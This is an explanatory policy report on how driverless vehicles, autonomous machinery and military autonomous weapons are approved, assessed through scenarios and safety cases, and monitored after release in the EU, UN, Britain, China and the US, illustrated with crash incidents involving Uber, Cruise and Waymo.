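Congress has also required yearly reports through 2029 on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems*. Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* describes a bill that would write the existing review into law and require fail-safe mechanisms, a way for operators to stop an attack, and records of how the weapon selected its targets. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls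 on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning* reported that a House committee's bill would extend the directive to mission planning.

In October 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which audits the US government for Congress, published some evidence on how the Pentagon follows its own guidance. It had surveyed officials from ten military AI projects. NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that six officials said their teams had identified risks in operational use, and three did not know whether anyone would keep monitoring their projects after deployment. The survey measured the projects against a 2021 memo on responsible AI, not Directive 3000.09, and ten projects out of more than 300 are too few to estimate how common these problems are.

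### Working machines: fences and outside assessment

The EU's Machinery Regulation, which applies from 20 January 2027, covers machines such as factory robots and driverless warehouse trucks. Manufacturers can assess many kinds of machine themselves, but an independent body must assess any self-learning system that performs a safety function, such as stopping a robot arm when a person comes near.

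The manufacturer's risk assessment must cover hazards that could foreseeably arise as the machine's behaviour evolves. The control system must keep the machine within its defined task and movement space, and people must be able to correct the machine at any time. Software that performs safety functions must record data about its safety-related decisions, and the manufacturer must make sure these records last for a year.

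The regulation allows a self-driving machine either to work in an enclosed zone with guards or protective devices around it, or to carry devices that detect people, animals and other obstacles. Cars on public roads don't have the first option. A fence with a gate that cuts the power protects a worker outside it even if the machine cannot recognise a person. In an open yard, the machine has to detect the worker, so its manufacturer faces much the same problem as a carmaker, although the machine moves more slowly and can simply stop.

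The regulation requires outside assessment for safety systems with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" that use machine learning, but does not define "self-evolving". A network that continues to learn in the factory clearly qualifies. It is less clear whether the term covers a network that the manufacturer trained once and then left unchanged, even though either could fail in an untested scenario.

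## Approval by scenario rules and safety cases

The European Commission's 2022 regulation on driverless cars sets out when an approval authority may stop asking for more evidence. Once the manufacturer's documents and working methods satisfy the authority, the remaining risk is "deemed to be acceptable for the entry into service of the vehicle type", without anyone having to measure it. The manufacturer remains responsible for safety throughout the system's life.

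To be approved, the system must handle a fixed set of scenarios and others that the manufacturer must identify. The authority also audits the manufacturer and runs its own tests.

### A minimum set with numbers

The regulation covers fully automated vehicles that carry people or goods within a defined area or along a fixed route, and cars that park themselves. Its minimum set of scenarios includes lane changes, turns across other traffic, hard braking by the vehicle ahead, pedestrians and cyclists crossing the road, motorway entries and exits, and toll stations. A manufacturer can leave out scenarios that fall outside the system's operational design domain.

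Cut-ins have the most detailed rule. Another vehicle moves into the lane in front of the driverless car, which is travelling faster by v. The driverless car must avoid a collision if the time to collision at that moment is more than

v / (2β) + ρ + τ/2

β is the car's deceleration, which the rule takes to be 6 metres per second squared. The car starts to brake after ρ = 0.1 seconds and needs a further τ = 0.3 seconds to reach full braking. If the car is 60 km/h (16.7 metres per second) faster, the sum is 1.39 + 0.1 + 0.15 = 1.64 seconds. Vehicles with standing or unbelted passengers have to brake more gently, so the rule allows them more time.

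| Speed difference | Most vehicles must avoid a collision above | Vehicles with standing or unbelted passengers |
|---|---|---|
| 10 km/h | 0.48 s | 0.74 s |
| 30 km/h | 0.94 s | 1.90 s |
| 60 km/h | 1.64 s | 3.63 s |

Few people could meet this standard. With the other car 1.64 seconds away, a driver who took one second to start braking would hit it while still going about 48 km/h faster than it.

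The rule applies only if the other vehicle was visible for at least 0.72 seconds before it cut in. It holds in all weather, but braking at 6 metres per second squared requires good grip. On wet leaves that reduce braking to 4 metres per second squared, the car would need 2.33 seconds. Its manufacturer would have to keep the system off such roads or propose different values. The regulation permits these if the manufacturer documents its assumptions, shows that the vehicle is still free of unreasonable risk and supports this with data from vehicles in service.

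A similar rule covers turns across oncoming traffic. It allows the oncoming driver 1.5 seconds to react and limits the braking required of that driver to 3 metres per second squared. At 50 km/h, the oncoming car must be at least 3.8 seconds from the crossing point to stop in time within those limits, so a driverless car may not turn across its path when it is only three seconds away.

### Scenarios the manufacturer has to find

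Each scenario in the minimum set involves a single conflict, but real traffic can present several at once. The manufacturer therefore has to generate further scenarios that cover reasonably foreseeable critical situations, including failures, and document how it generated them.

The regulation's method starts from the operational design domain. Engineers list the objects the vehicle could meet there, from lorries and cyclists to animals and shopping trolleys. For each object, they list what it might do and how the vehicle should respond. For example, a cyclist may ride in the vehicle's lane, in the next lane or on the pavement. If the cyclist crosses the road away from a crossing, the vehicle should give way, slow down or stop. Engineers then take these ordinary scenarios to extreme values and add breakdowns. They must support their ranges of values with evidence such as accident data, but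 the ranges should go beyond what has already been recorded.

The regulation does not specify a number of scenarios or a level of coverage. An authority may consider coverage and minimum thresholds for it, but must judge for itself whether they are high enough.

The Commission's rules set two conditions on the results. The system must not increase risk compared with manually driven vehicles, either overall or in any single safety-relevant scenario. A system that halved total deaths but hit more cyclists when turning right would therefore fail. The second condition protects cyclists from being put at greater risk to make others safer, but it is even harder to demonstrate statistically than the first. The Commission's indicative limit already implies about 30 million hours of driving without a death. If right turns cause 1% of deaths, showing that the system is no worse at them takes a hundred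 times as much driving. In practice, the evidence for single scenarios has to come from simulation and track tests.

### Tests and audits by the authority

A vehicle cannot be approved on simulation alone. The authority must also conduct or witness a minimum set of physical tests, for which it chooses the speeds, road curvature and positions. One test checks that the vehicle stays in its lane for at least five minutes. The collision tests cover 14 situations, such as a pedestrian who swerves in the vehicle's lane, a fallen scooter and several obstacles in a row. Another test checks that the vehicle does not overreact by braking harder than 5 metres per second squared for something it can safely drive over, such as a manhole cover or a small branch. Testers also feed false signals into components to imitate faults and observe the vehicle in real traffic.

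A few dozen test runs can expose only common failures, so they are more useful for checking the manufacturer's file. If the manufacturer predicts that the vehicle will stop four metres from a cyclist and it stops one metre away in the test, the authority has reason to doubt every simulated result that relies on the same model.

Where the authority has not run its own tests, it relies on the manufacturer's argument. It spot-checks whether the argument is logical, whether the vehicle contains the safety measures described, and whether the manufacturer completed its test plan.

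The authority also audits the manufacturer's safety management system, the processes by which a company finds, controls and follows up risks. An auditor might pick one report of a vehicle failing to detect a cyclist and trace it from the engineer who noticed the failure to the manager who could have delayed the release. The certificate issued after the audit lasts up to three years, and the authority can withdraw it if it finds serious problems that the company does not fix immediately. An auditor can discover within weeks whether a company loses track of known faults, and a company that does is unlikely to handle unknown ones well, though an audit cannot show that a particular vehicle is safe.

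### Parking without a sales limit

Until 2026, these rules limited each approved type of vehicle to 1,500 registrations a year in the EU. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) lifted the limit for automated valet parking, in which a car drives itself to and from a parking space. The Commission began with parking because the systems were ready for mass production and newer UN rules on steering and braking made full approval possible.

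In return, parking systems face a stricter rule on collisions. The car must avoid every collision with a road user or obstacle in its direction of travel, including those that cut in or cross, regardless of the time to collision. This is realistic only because the regulation caps the car's speed at 30 km/h, from which it needs about 8 metres to stop under the braking assumptions above. From 10 km/h it needs 1.3 metres. A car that passes gaps between parked vans, where a child might step out, will have to drive well below the cap.

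Testers place the "smallest relevant object" in up to eight positions, such as around a curve or just past the top of a ramp, and the car must stop each time. The manufacturer specifies this object, which the regulation defines as the smallest vulnerable road user that the system can detect. A manufacturer could therefore specify a standing child, in which case the basic tests would not include a toddler sitting on the ground. The authority sets the pass and fail criteria and can add scenarios, so it can prevent this if it notices the omission.

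### The UN rules

The UN rules that governments approved in June 2026 contain far fewer numbers. There are two versions because international vehicle law rests on two treaties. Regulation No. 185 belongs to the 1958 Agreement, whose members, including the EU, Japan and South Korea, recognise one another's approvals. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 belongs to the 1998 Agreement, which also includes the United States, China and Canada. Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) describes global technical regulations as non-binding templates. According to NHTSA, each member is expected to begin putting the text into its own law, and must explain in writing if it decides it cannot.

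Regulation No. 185 has not yet taken effect. A notice of 30 July from the United Nations (2026) gave the members of the 1958 Agreement six months to object. If more than a fifth object, the regulation fails. Otherwise it will take effect at the end of January 2027, except in countries that have objected or chosen not to apply it yet. A UN official also forecast January 2027 in CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self driving cars*, but UN News had reported after the vote that the rules would enter into force in about a month.

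Both versions apply to systems at Level 3 and above. A Level 3 system drives by itself but may ask a person to take over, while a Level 4 system never needs to ask within its operational design domain. The manufacturer must have an audited safety management system and test the vehicle in simulation, on a track and on real roads. It must also write a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use.

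*A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), by the law firm Sidley, quotes some of the draft's driving requirements, such as "the driving behaviour of the ADS shall not cause a collision", and points out that the draft sets no objective, quantitative performance requirements. The German trade magazine Autohaus called the demands on driving skill modest in *UN-Zulassungsregeln für autonome Autos*. That is fair if it refers to what the draft specifies, but a system that never caused a collision would outperform every human driver.

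According to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems*, the central standard is that a system must be free from unreasonable safety risk and perform at least as well as a "competent and careful human driver". The rules do not specify how quickly such a driver reacts. In the cut-in at 60 km/h, a driver who starts braking after 0.75 seconds can avoid a collision if the other car is more than 2.29 seconds away, while one who takes 1.5 seconds needs more than 3.04 seconds. A system that can avoid a collision only above 2.5 seconds would therefore fail if compared with the quicker driver but pass if compared with the slower one.

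A manufacturer could compare crash rates instead, but the average driver is too low a benchmark because the average includes people who are drunk or looking at their phones. If competent and careful drivers crash half as often as average, a system that crashes 40% less often than average still crashes more often than they do.

A proposal for the official guidance, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, lets manufacturers choose how to define the driver. They should explain their definition and allow for national differences, and the proposal ranks no approach above the others. This flexibility suits a text that must work in dozens of countries, but two authorities could both read the rules correctly and still reach opposite decisions on the same vehicle.

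Mutual recognition makes the first authority's decision especially important. In January 2026, Switzerland asked whether the draft's requirements on the competence of authorities also applied to countries that only recognize another country's approval. Britain's representative answered that they applied only to the authority that grants it, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026). A manufacturer can choose where to seek approval, so a lenient or inexperienced authority could in effect decide for all the countries that apply the regulation.

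Guidance could narrow these differences. GlobalAutoRegs (2026) lists a guidance document, dated 13 November 2026, which the UN forum received that month as an informal paper. It covers driving performance, safety management, test environments, safety cases and monitoring. GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document* (2026) gives March 2027 as the possible adoption date, so the first applications under No. 185 could arrive before authorities have agreed how to interpret the regulation. An earlier draft explained the rules without adding obligations. The guidance will explain little about how to judge the criticality of a scenario, because the experts on testing could not agree. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026) records their proposal to delete the passage on criticality and rely on older guidelines.

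Learned systems are also on the agenda for the next round of work. In October 2026, Japan proposed examining whether end-to-end systems need their own requirements. It was concerned that investigators cannot see how such a model reaches a decision, may be unable to reproduce the decision and may struggle to find the cause of an accident. *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026), from the FIA, the international federation of motoring organisations, describes the UN rules as the beginning of an evolving framework rather than "the definitive validation of this technology".

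### How to build and attack a safety case

A safety case consists of claims, arguments and evidence. Its main claim might be that a driverless taxi is acceptably safe in one city, by day or night, when there is no snow. No single test can establish that, so the manufacturer divides the claim into smaller ones until each is narrow enough to support with a test, a proof or a record. The table shows part of an invented case for the cyclist at the junction.

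| Claim | Evidence | An assessor's objection |
|---|---|---|
| The system detects cyclists early enough to stop | Results from 200,000 labelled images | Nearly all the images date from summer, and few show low sun |
| It brakes in time once it has detected one | A proof about the braking rule, and track tests | The tests used new tyres on a dry surface |
| If a sensor fails, the car stops safely | 500 simulated sensor failures | None of them happened on a railway crossing |
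| The list of hazards is complete enough | Reviews by experts, and few surprises in recent driving | The experts all work for the manufacturer, and recent driving was in one district |

Arguments connect the evidence to the claims, and they are often the weakest part of a safety case. Detecting 99.9% of the cyclists in a set of images supports the first claim only if the images resemble what the cameras will record in service and the misses do not cluster in one kind of light.

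A safety case can also be weaker than any of the claims it contains. If the main claim depends on ten smaller claims, and an assessor is 95% sure of each, independently of the others, the assessor should be only about 60% sure that all ten are true.

The best-known standard for such cases is UL 4600, which the American standards body Underwriters Laboratories first published in 2020. Koopman, who co-wrote the list of driving conditions discussed earlier, was its principal author. UL 4600 gives long lists of topics that a case must address, such as unusual road users, worn sensors, maintenance mistakes and ways in which people might misuse the vehicle. If a topic does not apply, the manufacturer has to say why. The standard also warns of common errors in reasoning and requires an independent assessment, but it prescribes no road tests and sets no pass mark for risk. The lists help most with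 omissions, because an assessor can use them to spot a missing hazard, such as a loose trailer, that they had never thought of. A case that conforms to the standard is thorough and well constructed, but it can still rest on a bad estimate.

Companies have published parts of their cases. In 2021 Aurora, which develops driverless lorries, released a framework whose main claim is that its vehicles are acceptably safe to operate on public roads. The supporting claims are that they are proficient, fail-safe, continuously improving, resilient and trustworthy. Waymo described its approach in *Building a Credible Case for Safety* (2023). Outsiders can use such documents to check whether a company has left out a type of hazard, but not whether its claims are true, because the companies keep most of the evidence private. In 2025 Aurora itself judged its case complete and began driverless deliveries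 between Dallas and Houston.

People who set out to show that something is safe tend to find evidence that it is. In 2006 a Nimrod, a British military aircraft, caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. It had a safety case completed the year before. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, reported in 2009 that the contractor had left about 40% of the hazards open and another 30% unclassified. He found that those involved had assumed from the start that the aircraft was "safe anyway" because the type had flown for more than 30 years.

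Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, argued in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011) that engineers should look for ways a system could be unsafe instead of building an argument that it is safe. She also noted how little evidence there was that safety cases worked. Her criticism is strong against cases that engineers write after the design is finished. It is weaker if someone with no stake in the result is assigned to find flaws in the argument, and the authority sees every objection that person raises.

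One such objection might have prevented an injury in San Francisco in October 2023. A human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi braked but hit her and stopped. Its software wrongly classified the crash as a side impact, so the taxi pulled over to clear the road and dragged her about six metres. Pulling over is usually right after a minor collision. An assessor challenging the claim that it is safe would ask when it could cause harm, and could identify the danger to someone under the car without statistics.

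How well a safety case is challenged depends on the assessor. The EU regulation requires assessors to be competent in ISO 26262, which covers faults in electronics and software, and ISO 21448, which covers hazards that arise without a fault. They must also understand the links with cybersecurity. The clause doesn't mention statistics or machine learning, although an assessor without knowledge of them will struggle to judge a simulated failure rate or a set of training images. Assessors also depend on the company for access. Under the EU rules, the manufacturer keeps the most sensitive analysis on its own premises, where the authority can inspect it. A small team that visits for a few weeks has to choose which of several thousand pages to read closely.

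### The dispute over an official catalogue

An authority that receives two safety cases cannot easily compare them. One company may report passing 99% of its 10,000 scenarios and another 97%, but the second may have chosen harder ones. If both had to run the same official catalogue of scenarios, the authority could compare their results directly. A catalogue would also help countries with little traffic data of their own, and companies would not each have to discover the same hazards separately.

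The main argument against a catalogue is that companies would design their systems to pass it. For example, in 2012 the American insurers' institute IIHS introduced a crash test in which the front corner on the driver's side strikes a barrier, and carmakers strengthened their cars. Four years later it tested the passenger's side of seven small SUVs that had earned the top rating on the driver's side, and only one did as well. Engineers could fit a driving system that learns from examples even more closely to a published list, by training it on those scenarios until it passes. Companies might also treat the list as the limit of their duty, and any list becomes outdated as streets and vehicles change.

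Opponents of a catalogue have prevailed at the UN for now. A workshop in Paris in November 2025 began with the idea of a scenario database. By the end, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Scenario-based assessments*, participants were working on a tool for sharing information that could help others create scenarios. The European Commission, Germany, the Netherlands, Britain and several industry groups supported that plan. Japan and the United States only questioned which group should do the work. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Report of the GRVA workshop on scenarios*, a later meeting excluded from discussion a catalogue, a database, regulatory scenarios and methods for deriving such scenarios.

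The UN working party set up a task force in September 2026. Under the proposed terms in GlobalAutoRegs' *ESRI*, it may suggest how countries should structure, exchange and publish information about scenarios. It may not propose scenarios for regulations, a regulatory catalogue or any requirement to use scenarios. It decides by consensus and has two years to report. If one country finds that driverless cars misread a certain kind of level crossing, the task force's procedures could help it warn the others but would not require manufacturers to test for the problem.

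Sharing information is useful, but it does not solve the problem of comparison. A better compromise would be to publish the types of scenario and keep the exact settings secret until the day of the test. The EU already does something close to this, because its regulation lists the types and the authority chooses the values. A company that prepares for every cut-in within a published range has done what the regulator wanted. The range still has to be wide enough, and the authority needs to add types that are not on the list, because a vehicle could handle every cut-in well and still fail at a level crossing.

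### Britain, China and the United States

Under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, a vehicle counts as self-driving if it can travel safely and legally without a person controlling or monitoring it. The act requires the government to write a statement of safety principles, designed to make authorised vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers" and to make British roads safer overall. Each authorised vehicle has a company responsible for how it drives.

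The Act also makes it a crime for that company to withhold safety information from the authorities or give them false information, with heavier penalties if someone dies or is seriously injured as a result. This addresses a weakness of any safety case, which is that the assessor sees mostly what the company chooses to show. It doesn't help when a company has deceived itself, as the people responsible for the Nimrod case had. In 2025 the government said it planned to bring the whole Act into force in the second half of 2027.

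China has moved faster and set more detailed rules. It took part in drafting the UN rules, and its ministry of industry said after the June vote that national standards would add more detailed technical requirements for Level 3 and Level 4 systems. Xinhua's *China co-develops first global technical regulation for automated driving systems* (2026) reports that they would also strengthen user training to prevent misuse. The mandatory standard, GB 44721:2026, followed on 30 July. According to GlobalAutoRegs, it applies to new types of vehicle from 1 July 2027 and to all types a year later. It requires, for example, that a Level 3 car be able to change lanes as part of reaching a safe stop if the driver does not take over when asked. This requirement is easier to test than a general duty to stop safely, but it commits every manufacturer to one solution.

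| Place | Approval before sale | What the driving system has to meet |
|---|---|---|
| European Union | By a national authority | Minimum scenarios with numbers, further scenarios, audit and tests |
| Countries that will apply UN Regulation No. 185 | By a national authority, which others recognise | Safety case and audit, with no numerical pass mark |
| Britain | By the government, once the 2024 Act is fully in force | Safety principles based on careful and competent drivers |
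| China | By the government | Mandatory national standard, more detailed than the UN text |
| United States | None at federal level; manufacturers certify their own vehicles | No federal rule for driving systems |

American federal vehicle standards cover features such as brakes, lights and crash protection, but not how an automated system drives. A company that certifies its vehicle to those standards can therefore put it on the road without any federal official reading its safety case, although some states require permits.

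The UN approach does not fit easily into this system because, as Sidley explains, federal law requires vehicle standards to be specific and objective. A stopping distance meets that test, but a judgement that a 3,000-page argument is convincing may not. Sidley thought the United States would almost certainly not copy the UN text into its regulations, though the text might influence what American regulators regard as good evidence.

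NHTSA is instead updating its voluntary guidance. On 31 July 2026 it invited comments on a list of 15 possible chapters, including safety cases, safety management systems, testing methods and driverless deployment. The comment period runs until 31 July 2027, though GlobalAutoRegs notes that NHTSA may extend it. The agency plans to release draft chapters separately and combine them later.

The SELF DRIVE Act, which Representative Bob Latta introduced in February 2026, would go further by expanding NHTSA's authority over automated vehicles and replacing the differing state rules with a federal framework. The bill will lapse if Congress does not pass it before its term ends in early January 2027.

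## Operating limits and monitoring after release

After approval, a driverless vehicle will meet scenarios that its manufacturer never tested and its assessors never asked about. Regulators can restrict where and when it drives, so that it meets fewer of these scenarios. They can also make the manufacturer report what goes wrong, so that engineers can correct a fault before it causes many crashes.

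### What an operating limit removes

In the cyclist example, with 20 factors of five values each, 10,000 simulators would need about 300 years to run every combination. Suppose the operational design domain (ODD) fixes five of those factors, for example by allowing only daylight, dry roads and one type of street. That leaves 5^15 (about 3.1 × 10^10) combinations, which the same simulators could run in about 35 days. Repeating each combination 149 times to catch occasional failures would take about 14 years, compared with 45,000 years if all 20 factors varied.

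An operating limit also protects against dangers that nobody has listed. A car that stays off freeways cannot meet a wrong-way driver on one, even if its engineers never considered that danger.

But the smaller count is right only if the car stays inside its domain, and conditions can change during a trip. Suppose a fleet that may not drive in rain makes 500,000 trips a week, and the forecast misses rain on one trip in 1,000. Then 500 trips a week will run into rain. The manufacturer can skip most wet-road scenarios, but still has to test whether the car notices the rain and finds a safe place to stop, which can be difficult on a bridge or in the middle lane of a fast road.

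Roadworks can change a mapped street overnight, with new lanes marked by cones and a worker directing traffic by hand. A manufacturer can exclude roadworks from the ODD, but the car still has to recognise them to avoid them. Emergency vehicles are harder to exclude, because they can arrive anywhere and their crews may tell drivers to break the usual rules, for example by crossing to the wrong side of the road.

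California officials can now restrict where autonomous vehicles may operate during an emergency. S&P Global's *California DMV adopts comprehensive autonomous vehicle rules for light- and heavy-duty fleets* lists emergency geofencing, an electronic order to keep out of an area, among the state's new powers. Vehicles must leave the area within two minutes, according to *California lets police ticket driverless cars, clears testing for autonomous trucks*, a summary by the news aggregator Particle News. An order helps at a fire that the authorities know about, but not in the minutes before they send it.

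### Permits in stages

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) adopted those rules in April 2026. *California Finalizes a New Regulatory Regime for Testing and Deploying Autonomous Vehicles* (Sidley, 2026) describes three permits that a company must obtain in sequence: for testing with a safety driver, for testing without one, and for full deployment. *California Approves Rules Allowing Automakers to Test, Deploy Heavy-Duty Autonomous Vehicles* (Fredly, 2026) reports that makers of light vehicles must drive 50,000 test miles at each testing stage, and makers of heavy vehicles must drive 500,000. Both must also submit a safety case.

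Ten cars that average 25 miles per hour for 20 hours a day can drive 50,000 miles in ten days. If nobody is injured in that distance, the failure-free formula gives 95% confidence only that the rate of injury crashes is below 60 per million miles, about 16 times the human benchmark of 3.77 that Waymo uses. A system that had injury crashes at ten times the benchmark rate would still have a 15% chance of driving that distance without one.

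The mileage requirement can therefore expose only very bad systems, and most of the evidence has to come from the safety case. The stages are more useful for limiting how many people a bad system can hurt before officials see it drive. They also give the DMV permission it can withdraw. Particle News' summary says that the DMV can respond to repeated or serious violations by limiting fleet size or routes, or by suspending or revoking the permit. The limits are valuable because an authority that can only suspend a whole service may hesitate to act on early evidence.

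Companies will also want to widen their operational design domains (ODDs) after release. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which represents carmakers and their suppliers in the United States, told NHTSA that incremental changes to an ODD should not require full recertification. That is sensible for adding a few similar streets. Adding freeways is different because it changes the speeds, the conflicts with other road users and the places where a car can safely stop.

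### What companies must report

NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) sets the current American reporting rules. It applies to crashes on public roads in which the automated driving system was on at any time from 30 seconds before the crash began until it ended.

| Deadline for the report | Crashes that companies must report |
|---|---|
| Five calendar days after the company learns of the crash | Someone dies or goes to hospital; a vehicle hits a pedestrian, cyclist or motorcyclist; an airbag deploys; a vehicle needs towing |
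| The 15th of the next month | Other crashes with likely damage above $1,000, and smaller ones if the automated vehicle hit something or was the only vehicle involved |

The five days begin when the company hears of the crash from any source, including a news story or a lawsuit, even if it has not confirmed the facts. A company that reports late or untruthfully risks a fine of up to $27,874 a day for each violation, with a maximum of about $139 million for a related series of violations. NHTSA publishes the reports, but companies may ask it to withhold the software version, the written account, and whether the vehicle was inside its ODD. If NHTSA agrees, outsiders cannot tell from a report whether an operating limit failed.

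In *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026), NHTSA estimated that it would receive about 5,400 crash reports a year for automated driving systems. It said it would keep the order requiring these reports unchanged while it works on making it a permanent regulation. The agency declined requests to add near-misses, fleet mileage and independent checks of the reports. It argued that reporting near-misses would add to companies' work and that checks would delay the first report. It described the order as an early warning of defects, not a way to compare companies, and said it could ask for mileage during an investigation.

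The argument about delay is reasonable, since NHTSA can check a report after receiving it. The argument against reporting mileage is weaker, because companies already know how far their cars drive, and without that figure nobody can tell whether 50 crashes are many or few.

The UN rules require manufacturers to report to the approval authority, both on individual occurrences and in periodic summaries. They cover more than the US order does. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* indicates that manufacturers must report failures to meet the driving requirements as well as collisions. Those requirements include obeying traffic rules, so a car that illegally passes a stopped school bus without touching anyone would probably be reportable under the UN rules but not under the US order.

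The definitions are still in dispute. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation objected that the draft UN threshold of "medical attention" could include someone who buys a bandage at a pharmacy. It also objected to counting every crash after which a vehicle needs towing, because minor damage to a sensor can disable an automated car. It asked for the American thresholds instead, although the American order also counts towing for these vehicles. SAE, the engineering standards body, proposed treating a performance problem as an unreasonable risk only if an analysis of its frequency and severity supports that, according to GlobalAutoRegs. Under that proposal, a manufacturer would not have to report a new fault as a risk until it understood the fault fairly well.

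In October 2026, Britain listed further defects in the UN text. According to GlobalAutoRegs, they include a logically inconsistent definition of "critical occurrence" and report templates that classify damage in conflicting ways. As a result, two authorities may be unable to combine the reports they receive. In Europe, safety assessment of vehicles in use "remains conceptual, not yet operational", according to Connected Automated Driving's *After-deployment continuous assessment of Automated Driving Systems* (April 2026).

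*In use monitoring of AVs Safety Monitoring Framework*, from the British transport research company TRL, proposes a different trigger for immediate reporting, which is any event that invalidates a company's safety case. The company would report other monitoring data periodically. One advantage is that even a harmless event can count as urgent. For example, if a safety case claims that the car always stops for school buses, a car that drives past one disproves the claim, even if no child is there.

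### Four incidents and a freeway ban

In 2018, an Uber test car in Tempe killed Elaine Herzberg, a pedestrian, after repeatedly changing how it classified her. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates American transport accidents, also found that the system's design did not allow for pedestrians who cross away from a crosswalk. People do this in every city, so the scenario was foreseeable, but an engineer who tested the car only against its design requirements would not have included it. Uber had also programmed a one-second delay before emergency braking, to avoid reacting to false alarms, and had switched off the automatic braking that Volvo had built into the car. The safety driver was looking at a phone.

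Uber later removed the delay, left the Volvo's automatic braking system on and put two people in each test car. The NTSB also named Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing as a contributing factor in the crash.

In San Francisco in 2023, a Cruise taxi dragged a pedestrian about six metres when it pulled over after a crash that had left her underneath it. Cruise estimated that a similar collision might happen once in 10 million to 100 million miles, and its cars had driven only about 5 million miles without a driver. But engineers could have foreseen that a person might be under a car after a collision. Evidently, Cruise either had not tested pulling over in that situation or had not acted on the result.

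Cruise recalled 950 cars and changed their software so that they would remain stopped after such a crash. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits, partly because the company had not told officials about the dragging. The DMV said it learned about the dragging from another government agency. Cruise later paid NHTSA a $1.5 million penalty for incomplete crash reports and a $500,000 criminal fine for a false one. In December 2024 General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business.

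American drivers must stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing and its stop sign out. In autumn 2025, NHTSA opened an investigation after a video showed a Waymo car driving around such a bus in Atlanta. By early December, the school district in Austin had counted at least 19 such violations.

Meeting a school bus is among the easiest scenarios to foresee, and Waymo said its cars did so thousands of times a week. They still failed in some versions of this scenario. In Atlanta, Waymo said, the car was leaving a driveway partly blocked by the bus and could not see the bus's lights or stop sign.

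Waymo changed its software in November and recalled about 3,000 cars in December, but the Austin school district reported violations after the change. The district had also asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road while buses were picking up and dropping off children, but Waymo declined. This simple operating limit would have removed nearly all the risk. The NTSB opened its own investigation in January 2026. In one case it examined, the car prompted a remote worker to confirm whether the bus's signals were active, and the worker wrongly answered no.

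In December 2025, a substation fire cut power to about 130,000 customers in San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars are programmed to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, and the company said they crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But some cars sent requests to remote staff to confirm that it was safe to go. So many requests arrived at once that the replies were delayed, and stationary cars blocked junctions until Waymo suspended the service.

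A test with one car would not have shown that requests for help can outpace the remote staff. Suppose the staff can answer 100 requests a minute, and 800 cars each reach a dark traffic signal every two minutes. If one car in ten asks for help, the staff receive 40 requests a minute and can answer them all. If half the cars ask, 200 requests arrive each minute, and the queue grows by 100 every minute. Waymo said afterwards that it would give its cars information about regional power failures, so that they could cross intersections with dark signals more decisively, and would improve its emergency procedures.

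On 11 November 2026, the California DMV barred Waymo from the state's freeways, restricting both its deployment permit and its driverless-testing permit (*DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA*, 2026). *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* (CBS News) reports that robotaxis had driven through construction zones. The DMV called the cars an "imminent hazard" (Kelety, *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*, 2026). Waymo referred to encounters on Highway 101 (FOX 11 Los Angeles, *Waymo ordered to stop driving on California freeways*, 2026).

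Waymo then stopped all its freeway driving in the United States. It had used freeways in five of its 13 operating areas (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). Freeway roadworks are foreseeable, but Waymo's testing had not prepared its cars for these layouts. Its strong injury record was not enough to establish that its freeway driving was safe, because the human benchmark covers only surface streets. The DMV's response was proportionate because it removed the part of the operating domain where the evidence was weak and left the city service running.

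The Tempe and Cruise crashes would both require a report within five days under the current US order. The school bus violations and the power failure would not, because the cars did not hit anything.

### Signs of danger before a crash

To find such problems before someone gets hurt, regulators must count something other than crashes. The European Commission distinguishes *lagging indicators*, such as crashes and injuries, from *leading indicators*, such as near-misses and risky behaviour. In aviation, American pilots have reported near-misses confidentially since 1976.

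The main advantage of monitoring near-misses is speed, because they are much more common than serious crashes. *SHRP 2*, a study that recorded ordinary American drivers, covers 34.5 million miles and contains roughly 2,000 crashes and 7,000 near-crashes, according to *Integrated Scenario-based Analysis* (2024). At the national death rate RAND used, there would be about 0.4 deaths over that distance.

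In October 2026 the Commission presented UN experts with a test of two possible indicators, distance to the vehicle ahead and time to collision. The test used 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes from SHRP 2 to measure how well each indicator separated crashes from normal driving. Distance scored 0.883 and time to collision 0.832 on *area under the curve*, where guessing would score 0.5. A score of 0.883 means that a randomly chosen crash will look more dangerous on that measure than a randomly chosen stretch of normal driving 88.3% of the time.

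These scores are good, but an alarm based on the indicator would still be wrong nearly every time it sounded. At a given threshold, it might catch 80% of crashes but also flag 20% of normal driving. If one stretch of driving in 10,000 contains a crash, a million stretches would produce 80 correct alarms and about 200,000 false ones. The indicator is more useful for comparing versions of the software. If the share of driving it flags rises after an update, the new version may be following other cars too closely.

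The scores may also overstate how well the measures predict crashes. In a rear-end crash, the distance to the vehicle ahead falls to zero, so a short distance partly describes the crash instead of predicting it. How much this matters depends on how long before the impact the researchers measured the distance.

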